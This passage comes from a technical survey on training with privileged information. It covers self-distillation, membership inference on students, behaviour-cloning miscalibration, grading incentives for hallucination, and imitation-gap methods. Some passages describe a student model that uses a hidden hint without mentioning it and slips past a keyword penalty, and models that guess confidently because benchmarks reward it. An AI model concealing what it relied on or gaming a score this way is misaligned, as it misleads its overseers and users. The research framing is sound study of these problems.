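| π-Distill, student objective only | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| π-Distill, both objectives | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, teacher objective only | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

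The airline results are unreliable because there were only 50 tasks and some scores varied by about 6 points between training runs. On the other tasks, π-Distill did better than a method that had access to the larger model's reasoning. Training only the teacher also improved the student because they share weights, which means unwanted behavior could carry over too.

Penaloza and colleagues noticed that the teacher and student differed very strongly at a few tokens that refer to the hidden information, such as "hint". They added a penalty for using these tokens too often, but it made little difference to final performance.

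Such a penalty can only catch the words on its list, so a student could avoid it by writing "as given above" instead of "hint". It would also miss a shop agent that had memorized order numbers from the hidden tool calls. The agent is supposed to look up a customer's account to find the order number, but it could enter a memorized one without the lookup, and its output would contain no suspicious word.

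### Why hidden information helped the agents

The agents had a reward, whereas plain self-distillation keeps training the model to copy the teacher even when this lowers accuracy. But a reward is not always enough to prevent this. In the image experiments, GRPO combined with self-distillation still did worse than GRPO alone.

The agents could also recover more of the hidden information. An agent without an order number can look it up, and a list of tool names mostly indicates what to look up. In the shop, training only the student worked best with tool names alone, where teacher and student differed least. But for self-distillation with a reward, the full tool calls usually gave the best results.

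In π-Distill, training also changes the teacher. A student without a hint is very unlikely to write "the hint says", so $J_T$ penalizes the teacher for writing it. This favors using the hint without mentioning it. Penaloza and colleagues found that some penalty on the difference between teacher and student helped in 17 of 21 settings, although they did not test whether it helped by reducing mentions of the hint.

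Another safeguard in their form of self-distillation is that the student comes first in the KL divergence. Suppose the teacher would start a phrase with probability 0.02 and the student with probability 0.0001. With the teacher first, the update to the phrase's score is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.02. With the student first, it is proportional to the student's probability times roughly the logarithm of their ratio, about 0.0005. The phrase's score therefore rises nearly 40 times more slowly at first.

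Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Penaloza and colleagues describe their analysis of what makes hidden information useful as observational, and they tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Telling which records a student trained on

*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an outsider can tell which records a developer used for training. The researchers trained five small open models separately on mathematics, medical questions and programming, producing 15 students. Each student learned from a larger teacher that also saw the reference answers. In the main test, the outsider already has the record being tested, including its answer, and can train similar models for comparison.

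They measured success by the probability that the attack rates a random training record as more likely to have been used in training than a random unused record. Guessing would give 0.5. Their attack averaged 0.875 across the 15 students, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each student. With only 1% of unused records wrongly flagged, it identified 46.5% of the training records on average, and 74% for one medical student model. A version that used only the student's text, without its token probabilities, scored between 0.66 and 0.85.

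This trace differs from a stored answer. The probability that one mathematics student gave to the reference answers barely distinguished training problems from new ones, scoring 0.516, while the full attack on the same student scored 0.916. Training had changed how the student responded to particular problems without making it noticeably more likely to reproduce their answers.

The students in these experiments trained on each record several times. The mathematics students trained on 512 problems for 126 steps with a batch size of 32, so each problem came up about eight times. In a separate test with self-distillation, the attack's score rose from 0.594 after 25 steps to 0.699 after 100. With the same batch size, each problem would have come up once or twice by step 25 and about six times by step 100. With a larger teacher, the score rose from 0.726 to 0.877 over the same period. These results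 are consistent with record-specific traces coming from repetition of a finite dataset, though longer training also changes the student in other ways.

The hidden answers may not be responsible for the whole trace, because training on a problem can leave a trace by itself. All the teachers saw the answers, so the experiments cannot show how much of the trace would remain if the teacher had seen only the problems.

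Good test results do not rule out this problem, since all 15 students became more accurate. Lu and colleagues tried two defences on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One was LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a few added ones. The other combined LoRA with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights and adds random noise.

| Training | Attack score, mathematics | Accuracy gain, mathematics | Attack score, medicine | Accuracy gain, medicine |
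|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.916 | 5.00 points | 0.967 | 3.98 points |
| LoRA | 0.646 | 2.50 points | 0.787 | 2.46 points |
| LoRA with differential privacy | 0.490 | 1.67 points | 0.504 | 0.04 points |

Differential privacy made the attack no better than guessing but also removed most of the benefit of training. The remaining gain in mathematics was 4 more correct answers in 240 attempts. Limiting the influence of each record should also make it harder for a student to store individual answers. It would probably do little to stop the student from mentioning a solution it has not seen, because that habit does not depend on any one record.

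## Demonstrators and graders who know more than the model

When people write the examples that a language model imitates, much of the privileged information is knowledge they never record. Leo Gao (2021) argued in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that such a model becomes overconfident where the writers know more than it does and underconfident where they know less.

Suppose a pharmacist answers customers by chat with each customer's file open. The file usually lists the customer's other medicines, so the pharmacist asks about them in only 5% of chats. A model that trains on the transcripts without the files also asks in 5% of chats, although it needs to ask in nearly all of them. In the rest, it gives advice that presupposes a list it has not seen. Gao explains this with the formula for the averaged teacher. If $x$ is the text and $h$ the hidden facts, then

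$$P(x) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(x \mid h),$$

so writing a reply is equivalent to guessing the hidden facts and then writing as if they had been in the input.

A model that knows more than its demonstrators learns to ignore what it knows. If a trainee doctor who cannot read scans orders a blood test before every diagnosis, a model trained to imitate the trainee will learn to order the test and repeat the trainee's mistakes, even if it could have made the diagnosis from the scan. Gao considers this less dangerous than the reverse case, though it wastes resources and can make people underestimate the model. The same model can have both problems in different subjects.

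The argument applies even when the model sees everything the demonstrator sees. In Gao's example, the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and rarely pays to use a calculator. A model trained to imitate this demonstrator will use the calculator just as rarely, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

Gao worries most that the failure goes unnoticed. An engineer could try to give the model everything the pharmacist knew, but people forget to record things that seem obvious. The output doesn't show what they forgot, because the advice reads the same whether the model received the list of medicines or made one up. When the model knows more than its demonstrators, the training loss doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model can match them perfectly while performing well below its ability.

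One reply to the post cites the analysis of self-delusion by Ortega and colleagues, and another cites a post called "Against Mimicry". Neither disputes the argument.

### Accurate odds, confident wording

Gao calls cloned models miscalibrated, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models trained only to predict text are usually calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. They reprint a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

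A model can be calibrated and still word its guesses with the certainty of someone who knew the answer. If it assigns equal probability to three dates for somebody's birthday, it is calibrated if it writes each of them a third of the time. But it states whichever date it picks as flatly as a writer who had looked it up. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

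They also prove a lower bound on such errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A calibrated model that rarely generated false statements would make this classifier accurate. Where the training data give no way to tell true statements from false ones, the model must therefore generate errors. Roughly,

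$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} \;-\; \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a related result says that if 20% of the facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This doesn't make errors inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise writes "I don't know" never errs, but it isn't calibrated in this sense.

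Unlike the contents of the customer's file, a person's birthday is determined by their name, so a student with enough data could learn it. But a student that has not learned a fact is in much the same position as one that has no access to it.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when training answers contain facts that a model does not know. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions. They sampled 170 answers to each question from the model and counted the fact as unknown if none was right.

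They then fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and those facts did little harm if training stopped before the copies learned them. After 50 passes through the data, when the copies reproduced every training answer, the harm was large. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Between those two points, its accuracy on the facts the original model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

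A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the training facts are unknown, learning them all should reduce accuracy by about 4 points. The observed drop between early stopping and the end was 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that its own knowledge did not support.

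Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented much of the damage. At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%, and about 22% incorrectly, down from 57%.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation of what the model writes when it does not know. If it cannot learn the right response to each unfamiliar question, it can still reduce its loss by learning one distribution of responses for all of them, which they call a "blind guess":

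$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal L(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the label or score for example $i$. Under cross-entropy, this is simply how often each response appears among the labels of unfamiliar questions. It is the averaged teacher for a student that can tell only that a question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were split evenly among all four letters. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each. On open-ended trivia, labelling unfamiliar questions "I don't know" taught the model to abstain on new unfamiliar questions. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions instead, the model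 abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

### Learned guessing or damaged memory

The drop in accuracy also occurs in newer models, but the explanation for it has changed. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

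Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts and found that the damage to existing knowledge depended on what the facts were about. Facts about city-like names, such as "Bergadena", led to errors about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply with the number of facts. Facts about random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42", did almost no damage, even with a million of them. If the models were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, this difference should not have appeared. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main cause is interference, in which new facts corrupt older ones that the model represents in a similar way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

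This weakens the 2024 results as evidence for Gao's argument but doesn't refute it. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, so they measure forgetting. Gao was concerned with questions whose answers the model never knew, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested such questions with more realistic training data. They took 3,468 crowd-sourced prompts and responses, split each response into separate claims, and quizzed the base model, Qwen3 4B, on each claim with five differently worded questions. Another model then rewrote the responses to remove the claims that the base model could not recall consistently, which were about a fifth of the claims that required factual knowledge. If too little was left, the new response could be a refusal. The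 table shows the results when the trained models wrote 500 short biographies.

| | Trained on original responses | Trained on edited responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims that the evidence supported | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

By these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. Some of the edited training responses were refusals, so the main comparison does not separate the improvement due to removing unknown claims from that due to demonstrating refusal. In another test, training the model on its own responses to factual prompts did not help, perhaps because those responses already contained its guesses.

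Labels like these require someone to find out what the model knows, whereas a grader needs to know only whether an answer is right. Finding out what the model knows takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort one dataset, and the sorting applies only to the model they tested.

### A grader's knowledge becomes an expected score

Let $r(o,a,z)$ be the score that a grader gives response $a$ when the model's input is $o$ and the hidden fact is $z$. The model does not see $z$, so its policy is the same for every $z$ that could accompany $o$, and its average score is

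$$\mathbb E_{o,z}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,r(o,a,z)\Big] = \mathbb E_o\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\bar r(o,a)\Big], \qquad \bar r(o,a) = \mathbb E\big[r(o,a,z) \mid o\big].$$

The hidden fact affects the best policy only through the expected score $\bar r$, so the policy with the highest average score is the best one for somebody with the model's information. This is also why the sailor did better by averaging durations than by copying the best route for each wind. If the task takes several steps, the score also includes the value of gathering information. A model that imitates the pharmacist rarely asks about other medicines, but one that is scored on safe advice has a reason to ask.

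Suppose a model's best answer to a question is right with probability 0.3, and seven other answers each have a probability of 0.1. If its demonstrators always gave the correct answer, a clone always answers too. It also samples from its odds instead of choosing the best answer, so it is right only $0.3^2 + 7 \times 0.1^2 = 16\%$ of the time. For a model that earns a score, the best response depends on the scoring rule:

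| Score if right, wrong, abstaining | Expected score of the best answer | Score for abstaining | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Answer |
| 1, −1, 0 | −0.4 | 0 | Abstain |
| 2, −3, −3 | −1.5 | −3 | Answer |
| 2, −3, 0 | −1.5 | 0 | Abstain |

The grader knows the right answer in every row, but the model should still guess in two of them. An informed grader trains a model to admit when it doesn't know the answer only if the scoring rule rewards doing so.

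Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with the rules in the last two rows and kept the rest of the training the same. As questions became less familiar, the model with the −3 penalty for abstaining guessed at random more often, and the model with no such penalty abstained more often.

Gao expected reinforcement learning to encourage calibration because overconfident agents earn less reward, but they earn less only if the reward penalizes overconfidence. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, the model should always give its best answer, however unlikely it is to be right, and nothing discourages it from sounding certain. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities less calibrated. The chart of GPT-4's calibration shows a clear decline after this training.

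### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under any grading scheme that gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Some answer has at least a small chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. This also applies to a model that can search the web, whenever the search fails to find the answer.

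They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair response that contains false claims. They argue that developers build models to do well on such tests, where models that guess look better than models that admit uncertainty. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, stresses that adding a few tests that reward caution is not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

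Their remedy is to state the penalty in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. An answer that is right with probability $p$ is then worth

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. The model with a 30% chance of being right should answer if the threshold is 0.25 and abstain if it is 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the threshold is secret, a cautious model wins under some penalties and a bold one under others. If it is in the instructions, one model can do best under all of them.

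The proof about grading is hard to dispute, but the claim about what causes hallucinations is less certain. A benchmark is not a training reward, so the argument depends on how developers respond to benchmarks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the incentive to answer anyway, but don't separate them experimentally. The paper compares unanswerable questions with questions that have a real but obscure answer, because the model's ability to retrieve an answer is nearly the same for both while the honest response differs.

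The 2026 review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* likewise treats it as a hypothesis that rewards favour answering. It calls for experiments that assign reward schemes at random and measure false answers, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions. The 2024 experiment, with its two reward rules, is a small version of this. It provides good evidence that scoring can cause guessing in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers trivia questions, but does not show how much scoring contributes to guessing by commercial assistants.

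In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, the blogger russabbott objects that the company's account confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. The distinction matters for text prediction, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true, but it matters less for the argument about grading, where the score already depends on whether the answer is correct.

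Later experiments support the narrower claim that changing the reward changes how often a model abstains. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" $s$, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $s$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. A model that never abstains never receives this reward, which may be why it sometimes helped to train the model on examples of abstention first.

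*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an open expression of uncertainty. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The total number of correct answers fell somewhat. Because abstaining always scored 1, the reward alone should have led the model to abstain unless it was certain. It still answered almost half the questions, so something else must have kept it from abstaining more, perhaps a limit on how far training could change the model.

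### Preference ratings

Many developers train assistants on human comparisons between two responses. A comparison is a kind of grade, so the rater's hidden knowledge affects the best policy only through an expected score. But the score measures the rater's preference, which may depend only weakly on which response was true.

Suppose a rater prefers a confident answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time when the answer is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, because the rater seldom checks. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, it wins $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 76\%$ of comparisons. If the rater instead checks every answer and always rejects wrong ones, the same answer wins only 27%, and the model should abstain. The rater's knowledge helps only as far as it affects the ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that annotators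 often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings inherit this bias.

Most systems use the ratings to train a reward model, which then scores new responses in the rater's place. If the reward model lacks the rater's knowledge, it has to estimate an average score for claims it cannot check. An average is the right score for training the policy, but only if it is taken over the kind of responses the policy writes.

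Kang and colleagues showed how this can fail by training a reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5. An automated fact-checker scored each text, giving +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. GPT-3.5 had a lot of knowledge that the reward model lacked, so claims unfamiliar to the reward model often had high scores. The reward model then overrated unfamiliar claims from a weaker model, most of which were false. They trained a second reward model on responses from its own base model, so unfamiliar claims were mostly false in its training data too. The table shows the average share of true claims after each kind of training.

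| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Copying reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, scorer trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, scorer trained on its own base model's responses | 64% | 80% |

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. If a better-informed person or model wrote the preferred response, this training is closer to copying a demonstrator, because the model being trained may learn to state facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings could apply to these methods but did not test whether they do.

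### Rubrics based on a reference answer

A reference answer is a demonstration if the model is trained to reproduce it, and the basis for a grade if someone uses it to check what the model wrote. The expected-score argument applies when it is used for grading. Scoring the model's answer by its similarity to the reference falls between the two, because the model doesn't have to copy the reference but scores best by guessing what it probably contains.

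Many rubrics turn the reference into a checklist and give points for each item the response covers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an item correctly. If the rubric gives 1 point for a correct item and does not penalise false ones, including the guess adds 0.1 points on average, so the model maximises its expected score by including every plausible guess it has room for. If the rubric also deducts 1 point for each false claim, the same guess lowers the expected score by 0.8 points.

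*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks for AI agents, compared scores from a rubric alone with scores that also took account of false claims. With false claims included, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 and rose from fifth to first. The eight systems that made false claims in at least 16.5% of their responses lost between 2.54 and 7.58 points. Differences between neighbouring ranks may not be significant, but repeated runs of the same system typically varied by only about 0.26 points.

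A better checklist does not help if the grader knows something about the request that the model cannot know. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones and means landlines. The model answers about mobile phones, and a grader who knows what the user meant marks the answer wrong. If 80% of such users mean mobile phones and asking for clarification scores zero, the model scores highest by assuming mobile phones every time. If the grader lets the model ask and then scores the final answer, asking first can earn full marks with both groups of users.

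## Training methods that reduce the imitation gap

Engineers can reduce the imitation gap by changing how the teacher behaves, when the student copies it, or where the hidden information enters training. None of these changes gives the student the missing information, so they can at most produce the best policy that uses only the student's observations. In the two-door example, that policy earns 9, while the informed teacher earns 10.

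### Penalising a teacher that is hard to copy

If the teacher is itself a policy in training, its reward can include a penalty for acting in ways the student cannot match. Messikommer and colleagues train the teacher to maximise the average of

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student would act differently. It also pulls the teacher's actions towards the student's in the situations it does enter. π-Distill uses a similar penalty for language models.

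Training repeats three phases: the teacher acts in a simulator and collects penalised rewards, the teacher updates its policy, and the student trains to match the teacher in some of the situations the teacher reached. Comparing the two policies at every step would require rendering a camera image each time, which is slow, so a third network learns to predict the student's actions from the teacher's observations.

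The main test used a simulated quadrotor drone flying among four pillars. The teacher received the distance to each pillar, while the student had a camera with a limited field of view. An ordinary teacher doesn't need the camera, so it may not point it in the direction of flight, and its student often cannot see the pillar ahead. The penalised teacher learned to turn the camera in the direction of flight. Its student succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 8% for DAgger and 5% for behavioural cloning.

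Most of that improvement occurred even without the penalty. A version in which the student shared the teacher's final layer but had no influence on the teacher reached a 38% success rate. The remaining 8-point gain was measured with three training runs per method, and success rates varied by 4 to 11 points between runs. Even the best student was far behind the teachers, which all succeeded in over 98% of flights.

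The two-door example shows a weakness in the penalty. Suppose the student has fully adapted to its teacher. If the teacher opens the right door immediately, the student opens each door half the time, so the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the teacher scores $10 - 0.69\lambda$. If the teacher listens first, the student can copy it exactly and the teacher scores 9. Listening is better for the teacher only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.44. The −100 for finding the tiger does not affect this threshold, because the teacher never opens the wrong door. The engineer therefore has to choose a $\lambda$ that reflects how much reward the student's mistakes would lose.

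Mammadov and colleagues criticise the method for depending on this choice. Messikommer and colleagues found it less sensitive to the choice in a drawer-opening task, where success rates ranged from 77% to 95% across four weights.

### A policy that runs on shared information

RAIL, the method of Mammadov and colleagues, aims to keep the hidden information from reaching the teacher's policy. Separate encoders turn the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two encodings of the same moment similar while keeping encodings of different moments distinguishable. Information that only the teacher or only the student has does not help with this matching, so the encodings tend to lose it. Another loss term keeps changes in the encoders from disrupting the policy.

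Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the teacher's encodings. At deployment, the student's encoder replaces the teacher's, and the policy runs unchanged, without any imitation step.

This works only if the reward cannot change the encoders. Otherwise they learn to pass on whatever helps the teacher, including the hidden information. Mammadov and colleagues tested this in a grid with obstacles, where the student had to turn around to see what was beside it. When the reward could change the encoders, the teacher succeeded in 99% of episodes but the student in only 18%.

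The table compares RAIL with other methods on four tasks. In Corners, the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher knows which. TunnelVision is the grid with obstacles. CollectHealth is a three-dimensional navigation task. In QuarterCheetah, the student controls a simulated runner and receives partly masked images. Each entry is the student's success rate, or its return in QuarterCheetah, averaged over five training runs.

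| Task | Cloning | DAgger | Penalised teacher | RAIL | Reinforcement learning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 49% | 98% | 78% |
| QuarterCheetah | −268 | −484 | 721 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

In Corners, a separate network predicted the hidden goal from the teacher's encodings with 25.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing, so the policy had to learn to search. Its perfect score does not show that it searched efficiently, because visiting all four corners takes at most 28 moves and the limit was 60.

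Reinforcement learning on the student's own observations also solved both grid tasks. Using a teacher did not improve final success on these tasks, and most methods that used one did much worse. RAIL had an advantage in the two tasks with more complex observations. Mammadov and colleagues attribute this to better encodings, which are easier for the policy to learn from than raw images.

RAIL has no formal guarantee that the encodings contain nothing private. It also needs the teacher's and student's observations of the same moments, which a simulator can supply but an archive of human recordings usually cannot. It cannot use a fixed teacher, such as a shortest-path program, because the policy has to learn from the encodings.

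### Hiding information from the demonstrator

An experimenter can withhold from a human demonstrator the information that the model will not have, since a human cannot be trained with a penalty. If the pharmacist in the earlier example had to answer customers without opening their files, the pharmacist would ask about other medicines, and a model trained on the transcripts would learn to ask too.

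Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, tested a related idea with a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes of the same shape. People operated the arm while watching images from cameras near its gripper. In one condition, software masked the hole in those images, so the operators had to try different angles until the peg went in. The student trained on recordings that kept the original images.

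The student learned from demonstrations with a square and a star. The table gives its success rate on these shapes and on two new ones, with 24 attempts per shape.

| What the operator saw | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Images with moderate random noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Images with heavy random noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
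| Images with the hole masked | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

This student had the information it needed, because it received the full images, but it trained on only two shapes. That is too few to learn how to align pegs of any shape by sight, but enough to learn a way of trying angles that works for many holes. The experiment is therefore good evidence about generalisation to new tasks but only indirect evidence about students that receive less information than their teachers.

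Blindfolded demonstrations are longer, so they also give the student more steps to learn from. To check whether this explained the result in a maze video game, Zisselman and colleagues trained another student on 4,600 informed demonstrations, which had as many steps in total as 2,000 blindfolded ones. That student still did poorly on new mazes.

They also prove a bound on how far the student falls short on new tasks. One term is proportional to $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ measures how much information about the particular task the expert uses and $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks. Cutting $I$ to a quarter therefore reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another term grows if the blindfold makes the expert choose worse actions. With heavy noise, the operators succeeded only 58% of the time, and their student also did badly.

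The method cannot help if nobody can do the task without the hidden information. It also requires designing a suitable mask for each kind of task and recording new demonstrations, which loses much of the convenience of an informed teacher.

### Copying only where the teacher is predictable

Sometimes the teacher is fixed and gives labels that the student can follow in some situations but not in others. In 2020, Weihs and colleagues proposed ADVISOR, which adjusts the weight on imitation separately for each situation:

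$$L = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[w(s)\,\ell_{\text{imitation}}(s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\ell_{\text{reward}}(s)\Big], \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aux}}(s))}.$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra output of the student's network, trained only by imitation, so it approximates the averaged teacher. When $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ predicts the teacher's action well, the imitation weight is near 1 and the student copies the teacher; when it predicts badly, the student learns mainly from the reward. For the car in fog, the divergence is $\ln 2$, so the imitation weight is $2^{-\alpha}$, or about 6% with $\alpha = 4$.

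In PoisonedDoors, a door with a fixed ten-digit code gives a guaranteed reward of 1. ADVISOR scored 1, while the best existing combination of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17. Its student presumably learned from the reward to avoid the other doors, and then learned the code from the teacher's labels. In the dark maze with a light switch that the teacher never uses, ADVISOR scored 0.45, while the best pure imitation method scored 0.11.

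Weihs and colleagues also tested ADVISOR in realistic simulated homes. When the task was to find an object, the method mostly sped up early learning. After a tenth of the training, it succeeded in 22.7% of episodes, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning alone. By the end, reinforcement learning alone was slightly ahead, at 31.6% to 29.9%.

A teacher's actions can be predictable and still be bad to copy. If the two doors are at the end of a corridor and the student can listen for the tiger only at the entrance, every informed teacher walks straight down the corridor. $\pi_{\text{aux}}$ therefore predicts the teacher's first steps perfectly, the weight there is 1, and the student learns to leave the entrance without listening. The reward takes over only at the doors, where the teacher becomes unpredictable but the student can no longer listen. ADVISOR also requires a reward informative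 enough for the student to discover what the teacher never demonstrated.

### Putting a price on exploration

Vuorio and colleagues address problems in which nobody can provide a reward signal. Their method uses the demonstrations to find a reward that would make the teacher's actions the best choice, given what the teacher knew. In the two-door example, the teacher always goes to the gold, so the inferred reward is high for gold and lower elsewhere. The method can't infer the penalty for listening from the demonstrations, because the teacher never listened.

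The engineer supplies that penalty as a prior, a probability distribution representing a belief held before seeing any data. The prior covers only the actions the engineer has marked as exploration. The method then finds the policy with the highest expected return under the combined rewards, assuming the student updates its beliefs about the hidden state as it acts.

The prior does not have to be accurate in this example. If listening always reveals the tiger, listening first earns 10 minus the penalty for listening, while guessing averages −45. The student should therefore listen first whenever the assumed penalty is below 55, so the prior can be far from the true penalty of 1. If listening can be wrong, the assumed penalty also determines how many times the student listens before opening a door. In experiments with 10 runs per setting, a lower assumed penalty led to more listening and more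 frequent success. When the prior made listening as rewarding as the gold, the student never opened a door.

The method also worked in a larger grid, where a middle range of priors led to similar behaviour. But in both tests, the researchers specified in advance which actions were safe ways to explore. They also gave the student the correct rule for updating its beliefs and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. With the same setup, a fruit-picking robot would need to be told in advance that turning a fruit is a way to learn about it, which is much of what its demonstrators didn't show.

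### Critics that receive the hidden information

Hidden information can also help evaluate the student's own actions without supplying an action to copy. Many reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a network that predicts the return, and reinforce actions that lead to a higher return than it predicted. The policy doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can receive information that the policy will never have. For example, if a hidden test result shows that a patient will probably do badly whatever the treatment, the critic can predict a lower return, so that a bad outcome counts less against the doctor's choice.

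Let $h$ be the student's history, $z$ the hidden information and $b(h,z)$ the critic's prediction. The policy's gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\big(G_t - b(h_t,z)\big)\Big].$$

Subtracting the prediction has no effect on the average, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a \mid h)\,b(h,z) \mid h,z\big] = b(h,z)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid h) = b(h,z)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

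The prediction changes how noisy the gradient is but not its expected direction, provided that the student chooses its action without access to $z$ and the prediction does not depend on that action or on anything that follows it. This holds however well informed or wrong the prediction is.

Many methods replace the rest of the return with the critic's next prediction, estimating the benefit of an action as $r + V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$. Because this estimate relies on the critic's prediction of future return, the critic needs the student's history as well as the hidden state. Andrea Baisero and Christopher Amato analysed this requirement for asymmetric actor-critic methods, in which the critic receives information that the policy does not.

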